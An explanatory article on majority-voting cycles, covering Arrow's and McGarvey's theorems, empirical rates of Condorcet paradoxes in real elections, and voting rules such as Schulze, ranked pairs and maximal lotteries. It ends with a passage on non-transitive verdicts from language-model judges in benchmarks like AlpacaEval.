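A group could therefore eliminate three-option cycles by counting only majorities of more than two thirds. Among the 20 voters, only C's victory over A is large enough, so the group would be unable to choose between B and C. But longer cycles can have larger majorities. If twelve voters rank twelve options in the same circular order, each starting with a different option, eleven of them prefer each option to the next one in the circle.

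### Any pattern of majorities can arise

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proved that majority voting among people with transitive rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences.

We can build such a pattern by adding two voters for each victory we want. To make x beat y, one voter ranks x first, y second, and the other options below them in any order. The second voter ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. For the cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, this takes six voters, two with each of the rankings held by Condorcet's three voters.

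So when majority decisions form a cycle, that is not evidence that any voter is inconsistent. Making these voters more consistent would not remove the cycle, because each of them is already consistent.

### What Arrow's theorem implies about cycles

Could some other rule turn individual rankings into a group ranking without trouble? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

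1. Whatever rankings the voters have, the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
2. If every voter prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
3. How the rule ranks x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No voter is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the rule always adopts.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions but fails the first because of cycles.

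A standard proof also relies on Condorcet's pattern. A set of voters is decisive if the rule ranks x above y whenever all of them prefer x to y. By the second condition, the set of all voters is decisive. The proof splits a decisive set into two parts. It supposes that the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second part C, A, B, and everyone else B, C, A.

The whole decisive set prefers A to B, so the rule ranks A above B. If the rule also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else. Otherwise C is at least level with A, so by transitivity C is above B, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else. A further step, using the second and third conditions, shows that a set of voters that can prevail like this on one pair is decisive on every pair. So any decisive set of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the argument eventually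 leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

A rule that awards points for each place on a ballot and ranks options by their totals can never produce a cycle. But it violates independence, because voters can change the group's ranking of x and y just by moving z on their ballots.

Some rules meet Arrow's last three conditions without producing cycles. Suppose a group ranks x above y only if everyone prefers x, and otherwise declares a tie. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, A, B, then A is above B, but C ties with both. This fails Arrow's first condition because the ties are not transitive. Still, the rule never produces a cycle, so some option is always unbeaten. However, one dissenter can block any group preference, and large groups would tie on almost everything.

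The theorem also doesn't show how often a rule violates a condition, since one bad set of rankings is enough for a violation. It covers only rules that use rankings, and Arrow later accepted that it does not apply to rules in which voters score each option.

### Deciding the result by ordering the votes

Committees often vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. With the 20 voters, the order of the votes decides the result.

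| First vote | Final vote | Winner | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 11 to 9 | C beats A, 14 to 6 | C | B |
| B beats C, 12 to 8 | A beats B, 11 to 9 | A | C |
| C beats A, 14 to 6 | B beats C, 12 to 8 | B | A |

If people vote for the option they prefer in each pair, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that an individual with a cycle has the same weakness if she drops each option as soon as another beats it.

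The first row shows how a legislator could kill a popular bill with an amendment. B is the bill, A is the amended bill, and C is the existing law. The amendment passes by 11 to 9, but the amended bill then loses to the existing law by 14 to 6. Without the amendment, the bill would have passed by 12 to 8.

Voters who know each other's rankings can use the same backward induction as the candidate dealing with the dean. In the first row, if A wins the first vote, C wins in the end, but if B wins the first vote, B also wins the second. The six voters who rank A, B, C therefore vote for B instead of A, their favourite, and the bill survives. The order of the votes still determines the result, but the person setting it needs to know how far ahead the voters will look.

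When options differ on several issues at once, the order of votes can matter even more. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that in such cases a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point in the space of options to almost any other. A simple illustration is three people dividing $100, each of whom cares only about her own share:

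| Proposal | Ann | Beth | Cora | Who prefers it to the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $33 | $34 | |
| 2 | $50 | $50 | $0 | Ann and Beth |
| 3 | $0 | $60 | $40 | Beth and Cora |
| 4 | $1 | $0 | $99 | Ann and Cora |

Three majority votes lead from nearly equal shares to $99 for Cora. Ann and Beth would then both vote to return to the first proposal, but if Cora sets the agenda, she can end the meeting before they can. Cora's gain also depends on Beth being short-sighted enough to accept the third proposal for an extra $10.

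The economist Charles Plott had found in 1967 that voting on several issues can still have a stable outcome if the voters' ideal points are balanced around a centre. Each voter who wants to move away from the centre in one direction must be matched by another who wants to move in the opposite direction. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, consider such a balance highly unlikely in a large national election.

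### How often do majorities have cycles?

Theorists often start by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three voters ranking three options then have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of ballots. A cycle occurs when each voter holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle can happen in six more. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6%, and it approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

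In *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives*, Kelly (1974) studied how the chance that no option beats all the others changes with the number of voters and the number of options. The number of options matters much more. In simulations with 25 voters, the chance was 8.4% with three options, 24.2% with five, and 47.5% with ten. The simulated voters ranked the options at random, which real voters do not do, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

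Ranked ballots from real elections give a very different picture. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in three collections:

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |

The total is 16 out of 1,936, or 0.8%. Some of the 16 may be ties, so the rate of cycles may be even lower. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) is consistent with this. It reports that the American elections it covers almost always chose the Condorcet winner, so almost all of them had one.

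Both American exceptions were close. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes in their pairwise comparison, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

The other was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first announced Resnick as the winner, then found an error in their counting procedure and gave the seat to Hutchinson. The error had nothing to do with the cycle, and after it was corrected, a majority still preferred Manigo to the winner.

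Cycles are more common in small polls. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, and 26% had no Condorcet winner. Many of these were probably ties, because the polls are often small. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier set of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

How often cycles occur also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of rankings, including sports results, and reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases. In a further 8%, an option ties with at least one rival but loses to none. The remaining 6% have no unbeaten option and so must contain a cycle. By the same calculation, the share with no unbeaten option is 35% for rankings of cities.

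Barbaro and Kurella studied a wider range of countries, 59 in all, using surveys taken after 253 national elections. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair by majority. Of the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

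They also checked for cycles among the parties or candidates that lost to the winner, because the search for a Condorcet winner does not detect these. Five of the 8,099 sets of three had a cycle.

This is strong evidence that cycles are rare among the main parties in national elections, but weaker evidence about politics in general, because the surveys left out minor candidates and asked about parties rather than policies. The results also depend on how ties are treated. Barbaro and Kurella mention Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, although every one had at least one party that lost to no other.

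Cycles may have occurred in a few other cases. Barbaro and Kurella judge from earlier research that cycles were likely in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American one. The political scientist William Riker argued that the US House of Representatives had a cycle in 1846 over the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. But he had to reconstruct the members' rankings, since no one had asked the members for them.

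### Preferences along a line

In 1948, two years before Arrow's theorem, the economist Duncan Black explained that many groups have no cycles because their members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged on a line, such as from left to right or from cheap to expensive, so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

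With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the median voter then beats every other option. The median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer it to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options on the right. It also works within any subset of the options, so every subset has an option that beats all the others in it. A cycle is therefore impossible, because no option in a cycle beats all the others.

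With three options, preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. No line works for all 20 voters, because each option is ranked last by some of them. Five rank B last (C, A, B), six rank C last (A, B, C) and nine rank A last. The best line is therefore A–B–C, which suits 15 of the 20.

Majorities can avoid a cycle even if some voters' rankings don't fit the line. If two of the five voters who rank the options C, A, B switched to C, B, A, then B would beat A by 11 to 9 and still beat C by 12 to 8. The cycle would be gone, although the other three voters' rankings would still not fit the line.

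Real voters' preferences seem to be close enough to single-peaked to avoid majority cycles. In the surveys that Barbaro and Kurella analysed, people rated parties lower the further they were from their own position on a left–right scale. In one comparison of three Dutch parties in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences, and fewer than 20% ranked the middle party, D66, last.

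The same Dutch case shows that narrow majorities do not always mean that a cycle is close. D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by eight. Reversing both results while leaving D66 ahead of GroenLinks would create a cycle. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third contribute to both reversals, and they made up about 5% of respondents. Extra voters with other rankings would mostly help one reversal and hinder the other, or help neither.

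Left and right do not fully explain people's ratings, though. Barbaro and Kurella needed two underlying dimensions to summarise them in 34% of elections, and three in 49%. McKelvey's result, which might suggest cycles here, concerns all possible combinations of policies, whereas these voters compared at most nine parties. Cycles could therefore be common among the policies a parliament might adopt even if they are rare among parties.

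Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles from arising, so the voting rule doesn't have to resolve them. A group can't decide to have such preferences, but it can sometimes make them more likely by narrowing the question, for example by asking how much to spend rather than which of several packages to adopt.

Splitting a decision into separate questions creates problems of its own. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker give an example with 13 voters and three proposals. One voter supports all three proposals, three voters each support a different pair, and nine support only one, with three voters for each proposal. Every proposal fails by 7 votes to 6, so the group rejects all three, an outcome no voter wanted. Condorcet's paradox has the same form. If we ask the 20 voters whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a majority says yes to each question, but no voter says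 yes to all three.

Discussing an issue may also lead people to see it along the same line, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens gives opinions, reads briefing material, discusses the issue and then answers again. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. For the 20 voters, that share is 75%.

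The share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that people had thought little about before. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase, so participants were not just converging on the same answer. But comparing answers from before and after cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the briefing. And in simulations by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy in 2021, discussion tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Deliberation seems worth trying where a cycle is likely, but a group still needs a way to choose when deliberation doesn't prevent one.

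### One person as a committee

Kenneth May, a mathematician who had reviewed Arrow's book on the subject, suspected that individuals could have the same problem as groups. The experiment in May (1954), *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
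| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

The students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and could not answer "indifferent". Seventeen students had a cycle, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 21 of the other 45 ranked the partners from most to least intelligent.

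Indifference alone would not explain this result. If all 62 students had chosen by coin flip, about 15 or 16 would have had a cycle, but the chance that 17 cycles would all go in the same direction is 1 in 65,536. Mistakes could explain some of the cycles. A student who ranks A, B, C and makes one mistake, on the choice between A and C, produces this cycle. We can't tell from May's counts how often students made such mistakes.

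*Transitive Mate Preferences* describes a later experiment in which people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. All four transitive models tested described the choices better than the four models that allow cycles, so May's result may not hold for choices of partner in general. The choices of 17 students out of 62 are also limited evidence for May's broader conclusion that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations.

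His explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. Ranked by intelligence, the partners are in the order A, B, C; by looks, B, C, A; and by wealth, C, A, B. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, so a person who chooses this way must reach the same cycle as a committee that decides by majority vote.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that preferring whichever of two options is better on most criteria is the special case of Tversky's additive difference model in which every advantage counts equally, whatever its size. By McGarvey's theorem, someone who follows this rule could have any pattern of pairwise preferences, given enough criteria.

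Arrow's theorem also applies to her if she knows only how the options rank on each criterion. But its fourth condition, which rules out a dictator, matters less here, because a person who lets intelligence decide every choice overrides only her own other concerns and not other people. The 21 students who ranked the partners by intelligence may have done this.

A person can also escape a cycle by considering how much better one option is on each criterion, for example by accepting a small loss in looks for a large gain in wealth. This is much harder for a committee, because its members would have to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

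Individuals can't always resolve a cycle this way. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice buying a computer who knows only how several consumer magazines rank the models. If the majority rankings form a cycle, she can't resolve it by trading off criteria, because she has none of her own. She has only the information that a committee would have after counting its votes. A developer who trains a language model on many people's comparisons can be in much the same position.

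## Voting rules that still choose when the majority is cyclic

Suppose the 20 voters have finished their discussion, still have a cycle, and must now choose using only their votes: A beats B by 11 to 9, B beats C by 12 to 8, and C beats A by 14 to 6. Some voting rules overrule one of the three majorities and rank the options by the other two. Others keep all three majorities and return a group of options or a lottery.

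### Overruling the weakest majority

A ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the three majorities. The natural one to overrule is A's win over B, because its margin of 2 is the smallest. Three well-known rules do this with the 20 voters, by different methods.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. It has three steps:

1. Sort the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
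2. Accept each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with majorities already accepted.
3. Rank the options by the accepted majorities.

Here the rule accepts C over A (margin 8) and B over C (margin 4). It then skips A over B (margin 2) because that would complete the cycle, so the ranking is B, C, A.

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, compares options through chains of majorities instead:

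1. Give each chain the strength of its weakest link, so that "B beats C, C beats A" has strength 4.
2. For each pair, find the strongest chain in each direction.
3. Rank x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the one from y to x.

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first | Strongest chain from the second |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B–C, strength 4 | C–A–B, strength 2 |
| B and A | B–C–A, strength 4 | A–B, strength 2 |
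| C and A | C–A, strength 8 | A–B–C, strength 2 |

The result is again B, C, A. These comparisons never form a cycle. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) restates Schulze's result that if all the margins differ, a single option wins.

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that scores each possible ranking by how many of the voters' pairwise preferences it agrees with. The ranking with the highest score wins. The 20 voters have three pairwise preferences each, 60 in all.

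| Ranking | Preferences it agrees with |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 9 + 12 + 14 = 35 |
| C, A, B | 11 + 8 + 14 = 33 |
| C, B, A | 9 + 8 + 14 = 31 |
| A, B, C | 11 + 12 + 6 = 29 |
| B, A, C | 9 + 12 + 6 = 27 |
| A, C, B | 11 + 8 + 6 = 25 |

The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from six for three options to 3,628,800 for ten. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the best ranking under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of steps in Schulze's method grows only with the cube of the number of options. The difficulty of Kemeny's rule matters less than it sounds for ordinary elections, because if every member of some group of options beats every option outside it, the rule ranks the whole group above the rest. The search therefore only has to order the options within each cycle.

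With four or more options, the three rules can disagree. By McGarvey's theorem, some group of voters has these majorities:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| D over A | 12 |
| A over C | 10 |
| B over C | 8 |
| C over D | 6 |
| A over B | 4 |
| B over D | 2 |

Ranked pairs skips C over D and B over D, so it returns D, A, B, C, as does Kemeny's rule. Schulze's method elects B instead, because B's only loss is to A, by 4, and the chain from B through C and D back to A has strength 6. Ranked pairs cannot use that chain because it has already skipped the link from C to D. B seems easier to defend as the winner, since D loses twice, once by 6. But any ranking with B on top overrules margins that total at least 10, while the ranking with D on top overrules only 8.

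### Organisations that vote this way

Schulze proposed his method in 1997. By his own count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total use it as of October 2026. They include the software projects Gentoo and KDE, the Pirate Party of Sweden, the Spanish party Podemos, and the town of Silla in Spain, which adopted it for referendums. The Wikimedia Foundation used it to elect board members in 2008, 2009 and 2011. The count includes organisations that use the method only because their voting software does.

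Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, adopted the method in 2003 by 144 votes to 16. In 2021 its members voted on whether to make a statement about Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2021) show a cycle:

| Winning proposal | Losing proposal | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Call for the foundation's board to go | Discourage collaboration with the foundation | 139 to 131 |
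| Discourage collaboration with the foundation | Call on it to improve its governance | 150 to 140 |
| Call on it to improve its governance | Call for the foundation's board to go | 156 to 146 |

The cycle did not affect the result, because making no public statement beat every other option. But it beat the governance proposal by only 197 to 196. If one voter had swapped those two options in their ranking, the cycle would have included the top options, and none would have beaten all the others. Two members gave different accounts of which option would then have won.

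Neil McGovern thought the rule would drop the majority with the smallest margin, a single vote, so making no statement would still win. Kurt (2021), in *General Resolution*, replied that Debian measures a majority by the number of votes on the winning side. By that measure this majority, with 197 votes, is fairly strong. The rule would drop four others first, and the governance proposal would win.

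The two measures can disagree because Debian's voters may leave options tied or unranked. Schulze shows that the measures order the majorities the same way if everyone ranks every option without ties. A group that allows ties or unranked options therefore has to choose the measure in advance, or it may end up with two defensible winners.

Another member, Barak Pearlmutter, questioned whether Debian should choose at all in such a case. If the winner is part of a cycle, a majority prefers something else to it. Debian must have a leader, so it has to accept such a winner in a leadership election, but it does not have to issue a statement and could return to the question later. This seems right where doing nothing is harmless. Where it is not, putting off the decision lets the status quo win by default.

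### Counting points instead

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none. The 20 voters give C 22 points, B 21 and A 17, so C wins, although 12 of them prefer B to C.

An option gets one point each time a voter prefers it to another option. C gets 14 points against A and 8 against B, so its large win over A makes up for its loss to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as favouring broad acceptability over winning particular pairs. That is a reasonable aim, but the rule can reject a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each rival, but B wins by 7 points to 6.

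Borda's count also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose someone nominates B′, a slightly worse copy of B that all 20 voters rank directly below it. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B now has 41, C has 30, A has 28 and B′ has 21. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

Kemeny's rule has the same weakness. If two copies of A are added and every voter ranks them directly below A, putting B first means overruling three majorities with a margin of 2 each, a total of 6. Putting C first means overruling only B's win over C, which has a margin of 4, so Kemeny's rule elects C instead of B. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method still elect B because they never add margins together.

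### Returning a group of options

All the rules so far eliminate the cycle. A more cautious approach is to keep every option in it and rule out only those that lose to all of them. The standard way to do this is to find the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, often called the Smith set or top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, that option is the group's only member.

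The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, can choose an option outside this group. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 10, and each beats D by 2. Maximin elects D, even though D loses to every other option. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule would choose A, B or C. In random simulations that Schulze cites, his method and maximin agreed in almost 99% of cases, so this difference should seldom matter in practice.

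The group can also be too large. Take three voters with the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and D, A, B, C. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the smallest group contains all four, including C, even though all three voters prefer B to C. If they vote on A against B, then the winner against D, then that winner against C, they elect C.

A refinement called the uncovered set removes C and keeps the other three options. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. B covers C because it beats C and also beats D, the only option that C beats. Anyone who would propose C therefore has a reason to propose B instead.

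For the 20 voters, both the smallest group and the refinement keep A, B and C, because in a cycle of three each option beats exactly one other and none covers another. The voters would still need another way to choose among them.

### Finding a lottery that no option beats

A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that no option or other lottery has a positive expected majority margin over the lottery. Germain Kreweras described such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984. Fishburn's theory of cyclic preferences also averages a number for each pair of options.

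To see why one always exists, imagine a game between Ann and Ben. Each secretly names an option, and Ben pays Ann the majority margin of her option over his, in dollars. If the margin is negative, Ann pays Ben.

| | Ben names A | Ben names B | Ben names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann names A | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Ann names B | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann names C | 8 | −4 | 0 |

Ben can beat any option Ann names if he guesses it, but she can choose at random. Let v be the highest average payment she can guarantee herself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that Ben can also choose at random in a way that keeps her average payment from exceeding v.

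Ben can therefore guarantee an average of −v. But the game is the same for both players, so the most he can guarantee is also v. So v = −v, which means v is zero. Ann therefore has a lottery that doesn't lose on average to any option, and so doesn't lose on average to any lottery over the options either. The argument works for any number of options and any margins.

For the 20 voters, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery must tie with each option:

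- against A: 8c − 2b = 0
- against B: 2a − 4c = 0
- against C: 4b − 8a = 0

So b is four times c, and a is twice c. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, A gets 2/7, B gets 4/7 and C gets 1/7. As a check, the expected margin is 4/7 × (−2) + 1/7 × 8 = 0 against A, 2/7 × 2 + 1/7 × (−4) = 0 against B, and 2/7 × (−8) + 4/7 × 4 = 0 against C.

In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B is the most likely here because the margin between C and A is the largest. With more options, a computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming.

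If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. There can be more than one maximal lottery when some majorities tie, but there is exactly one when an odd number of voters each rank all the options without ties. The options that a maximal lottery can draw form the essential set, which is a further refinement of the smallest group. In the example with three voters and four options, the lottery gives A, B and D a probability of one third each and C a probability of zero.

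### Merged groups and near copies

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies two conditions, given some technical requirements such as continuity.

The first condition is that adding a near copy of an option, which every voter ranks next to the original, should not change the other options' chances. The two versions should divide the original's chance as they would if they were the only options. Suppose C comes in two such versions, and 12 of the 20 voters prefer the first. Under maximal lotteries, A keeps its 2/7 chance and B its 4/7, and the first version of C gets the remaining 1/7 because a majority prefers it to the second.

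The second condition is that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule all break this condition. All three elect B when the 20 voters vote alone. Suppose nine other people vote separately, five with the ranking B, A, C and four with A, B, C. This group also elects B, which beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 9 to 0. But among all 29 voters, A beats both B and C by 15 to 14, so the three rules elect A.

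H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can avoid such reversals if it returns options instead of lotteries. Borda's count avoids them because points from separate groups add up, but it is sensitive to copies. A lottery that picks a voter at random and takes her favourite also passes the test for merged groups. It fails the condition on copies because it divides the chance between two versions of an option according to how many voters rank each first, and that split can differ from the one with only those two on the menu when some voters prefer a third option to both.

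A voter who puts A first, for example, then has no say in how the two versions of C share their chance.

The original proof works with shares of the electorate. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to a finite number of voters. They also point out that the uniqueness result requires an unlimited number of possible options, because otherwise some slightly different methods also satisfy both conditions.

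The condition on merged groups applies only when both groups choose the same lottery, so it rules out less than it may seem to. In the example, the 20 voters give B a chance of 4/7 and the nine choose B for certain, so maximal lotteries satisfy the condition even though B's chance falls to zero when the groups vote together. For a committee that votes once, resistance to copies is probably more useful, and ranked pairs and Schulze's method offer a good deal of it without choosing the winner at random.

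### Is it acceptable to draw lots?

Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in an election for president. They think it suits small decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song a radio station plays next. Over many draws, each option is chosen about as often as its probability implies. A group can also use the probabilities to divide a budget or a block of time without a draw.

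They also reply that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in political elections. Any rule that treats all voters and options equally must sometimes choose at random anyway. With Condorcet's three voters, for example, nothing in the votes distinguishes A, B and C.

The 20 voters are a harder case, because their votes do distinguish the options. C beats A by 14 to 6, but A is twice as likely to win the draw. If one of the six voters with the ranking B, C, A moves C to the bottom, C's margin over A falls from 8 to 6, but C's chance of winning the draw rises from 1/7 to 1/6. In the game, Ann names C mainly to win against A, so when C wins less from A, she has to name it more often to get the same protection against A. This makes sense as a strategy, but it is hard to justify to a voter who ranked C lower. Schulze's method never penalises an option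 in this way for moving up a ballot.

### Voters who do better by staying at home

In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that if there are at least four options and at least 25 voters, every deterministic rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one sometimes gives a voter a better result if she does not vote. The next table shows how this can happen. The first column of margins comes from 32 voters, and the second includes two more, who both rank the options A, B, C, D.

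| Majority | Margin without the two | Margin with the two |
|---|---|---|
| B over D | 10 | 12 |
| C over A | 8 | 6 |
| D over C | 6 | 4 |
| A over B | 4 | 6 |
| C over B | 2 | 0 |
| D over A | 2 | 0 |

Without the two voters, the weakest link in the cycle A–B–D–C–A is A over B, and ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule all elect B. The two new votes strengthen A's win over B and weaken D's win over C, so D over C becomes the weakest link and all three rules elect C. Both new voters prefer B to C, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

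Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that with four options the theorem holds only if there are at least 12 voters. They translated the question into a logical formula and had a computer search for a rule that avoids the no-show paradox. For up to 11 voters, the computer found one, which was compatible with maximin in 99.8% of cases. For 12 voters, it showed that no such rule exists, and they turned that result into a proof that people can check. Kemeny's rule already has the paradox with four voters. With three options, maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties avoids it entirely.

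Maximal lotteries offer a weaker guarantee. Let p be the lottery chosen without a certain voter, and q the lottery chosen with her. She is at least as likely to prefer a draw from q to a draw from p as the other way round. Among the other voters, the expected margin of q over p is at most zero, because no lottery beats p. Adding her vote makes that margin at least zero, because no lottery then beats q. Her vote is the only addition, so she cannot be more likely to prefer the draw from p.

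However, Brandt and colleagues show that with at least four options and 12 voters, no lottery method that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one can guarantee that voting raises a voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

### The four tests

All these methods return a result for every set of votes, but the smallest group and its refinements may leave several options to choose from. The others need a further step only to break ties.

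None of the methods protects a group from a sure loss if the group applies it separately to each trade. With only two options, ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Kemeny's rule, Borda's count and maximal lotteries all follow the majority, so the 20 voters would swap B for A, A for C and C for B, and a trader could charge them for each swap. To avoid this, the voters must keep to their original ranking or draw, even when a majority would prefer something else. For example, if the draw produces A, 14 of the 20 will want to replace it with C. A committee's rules of procedure can forbid reopening a decision, which may make resolute choice easier for a group than for a person.

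Borda's count is the only one of these five that can fail to pick a Condorcet winner.

The fourth test, stability under small changes, is the hardest. Suppose two of the three voters with the ranking C, B, A move A above B. A's margin over B rises from 2 to 6, so B's majority over C is now the smallest. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule all change the winner from B to C, although the majority still prefers the same option in every pair. These two voters like C best, so they have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

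Under maximal lotteries, the same change raises C's chance from 1/7 to 1/3. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory (2023)*, which applies voting rules to ranking AI agents, notes that randomising avoids some strategic manipulation, but here the two voters still gain from changing their votes. However, the probabilities change gradually, so in a large electorate two voters would barely affect them as long as no majority changed direction.

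But when a majority changes direction, the lottery's probabilities can jump even when the other rules' winner stays the same. In the Minneapolis council election that Todd and Volić describe, the weakest majority in the cycle was Worlobah's over Arab, so ranked pairs would have elected Arab. A maximal lottery would have given Worlobah a 72% chance, Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. If eight voters had moved Arab above Worlobah and so removed the cycle, Arab's chance in the lottery would have jumped to 100%, while ranked pairs would still have elected her.

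## Language models as judges: fitting one ranking to cyclic verdicts

Developers of language models also have to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Many requests, such as those for a poem or travel advice, have no answer key. To compare two models on them, developers give both the same request and ask a judge which answer is better. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is often another language model. After several hundred requests, each model has a win rate against every model it was compared with.

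Comparing every pair among twenty models takes 190 comparisons. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, avoids most of them by comparing every model with the same baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranking the models by win rate. If X beats the baseline 30% of the time and Y beats it 25% of the time, X ranks above Y, although the judge has never compared the two. This is reasonable if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the language model with the higher score then has the higher win rate against any baseline. But if the judge's verdicts form a cycle, Y may well beat X in a direct comparison.

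### Changing the baseline

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with answers from 20 models. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

The next table gives the share of instructions on which a judge's verdicts about three models were not transitive. In the columns marked "ties", an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie.

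| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

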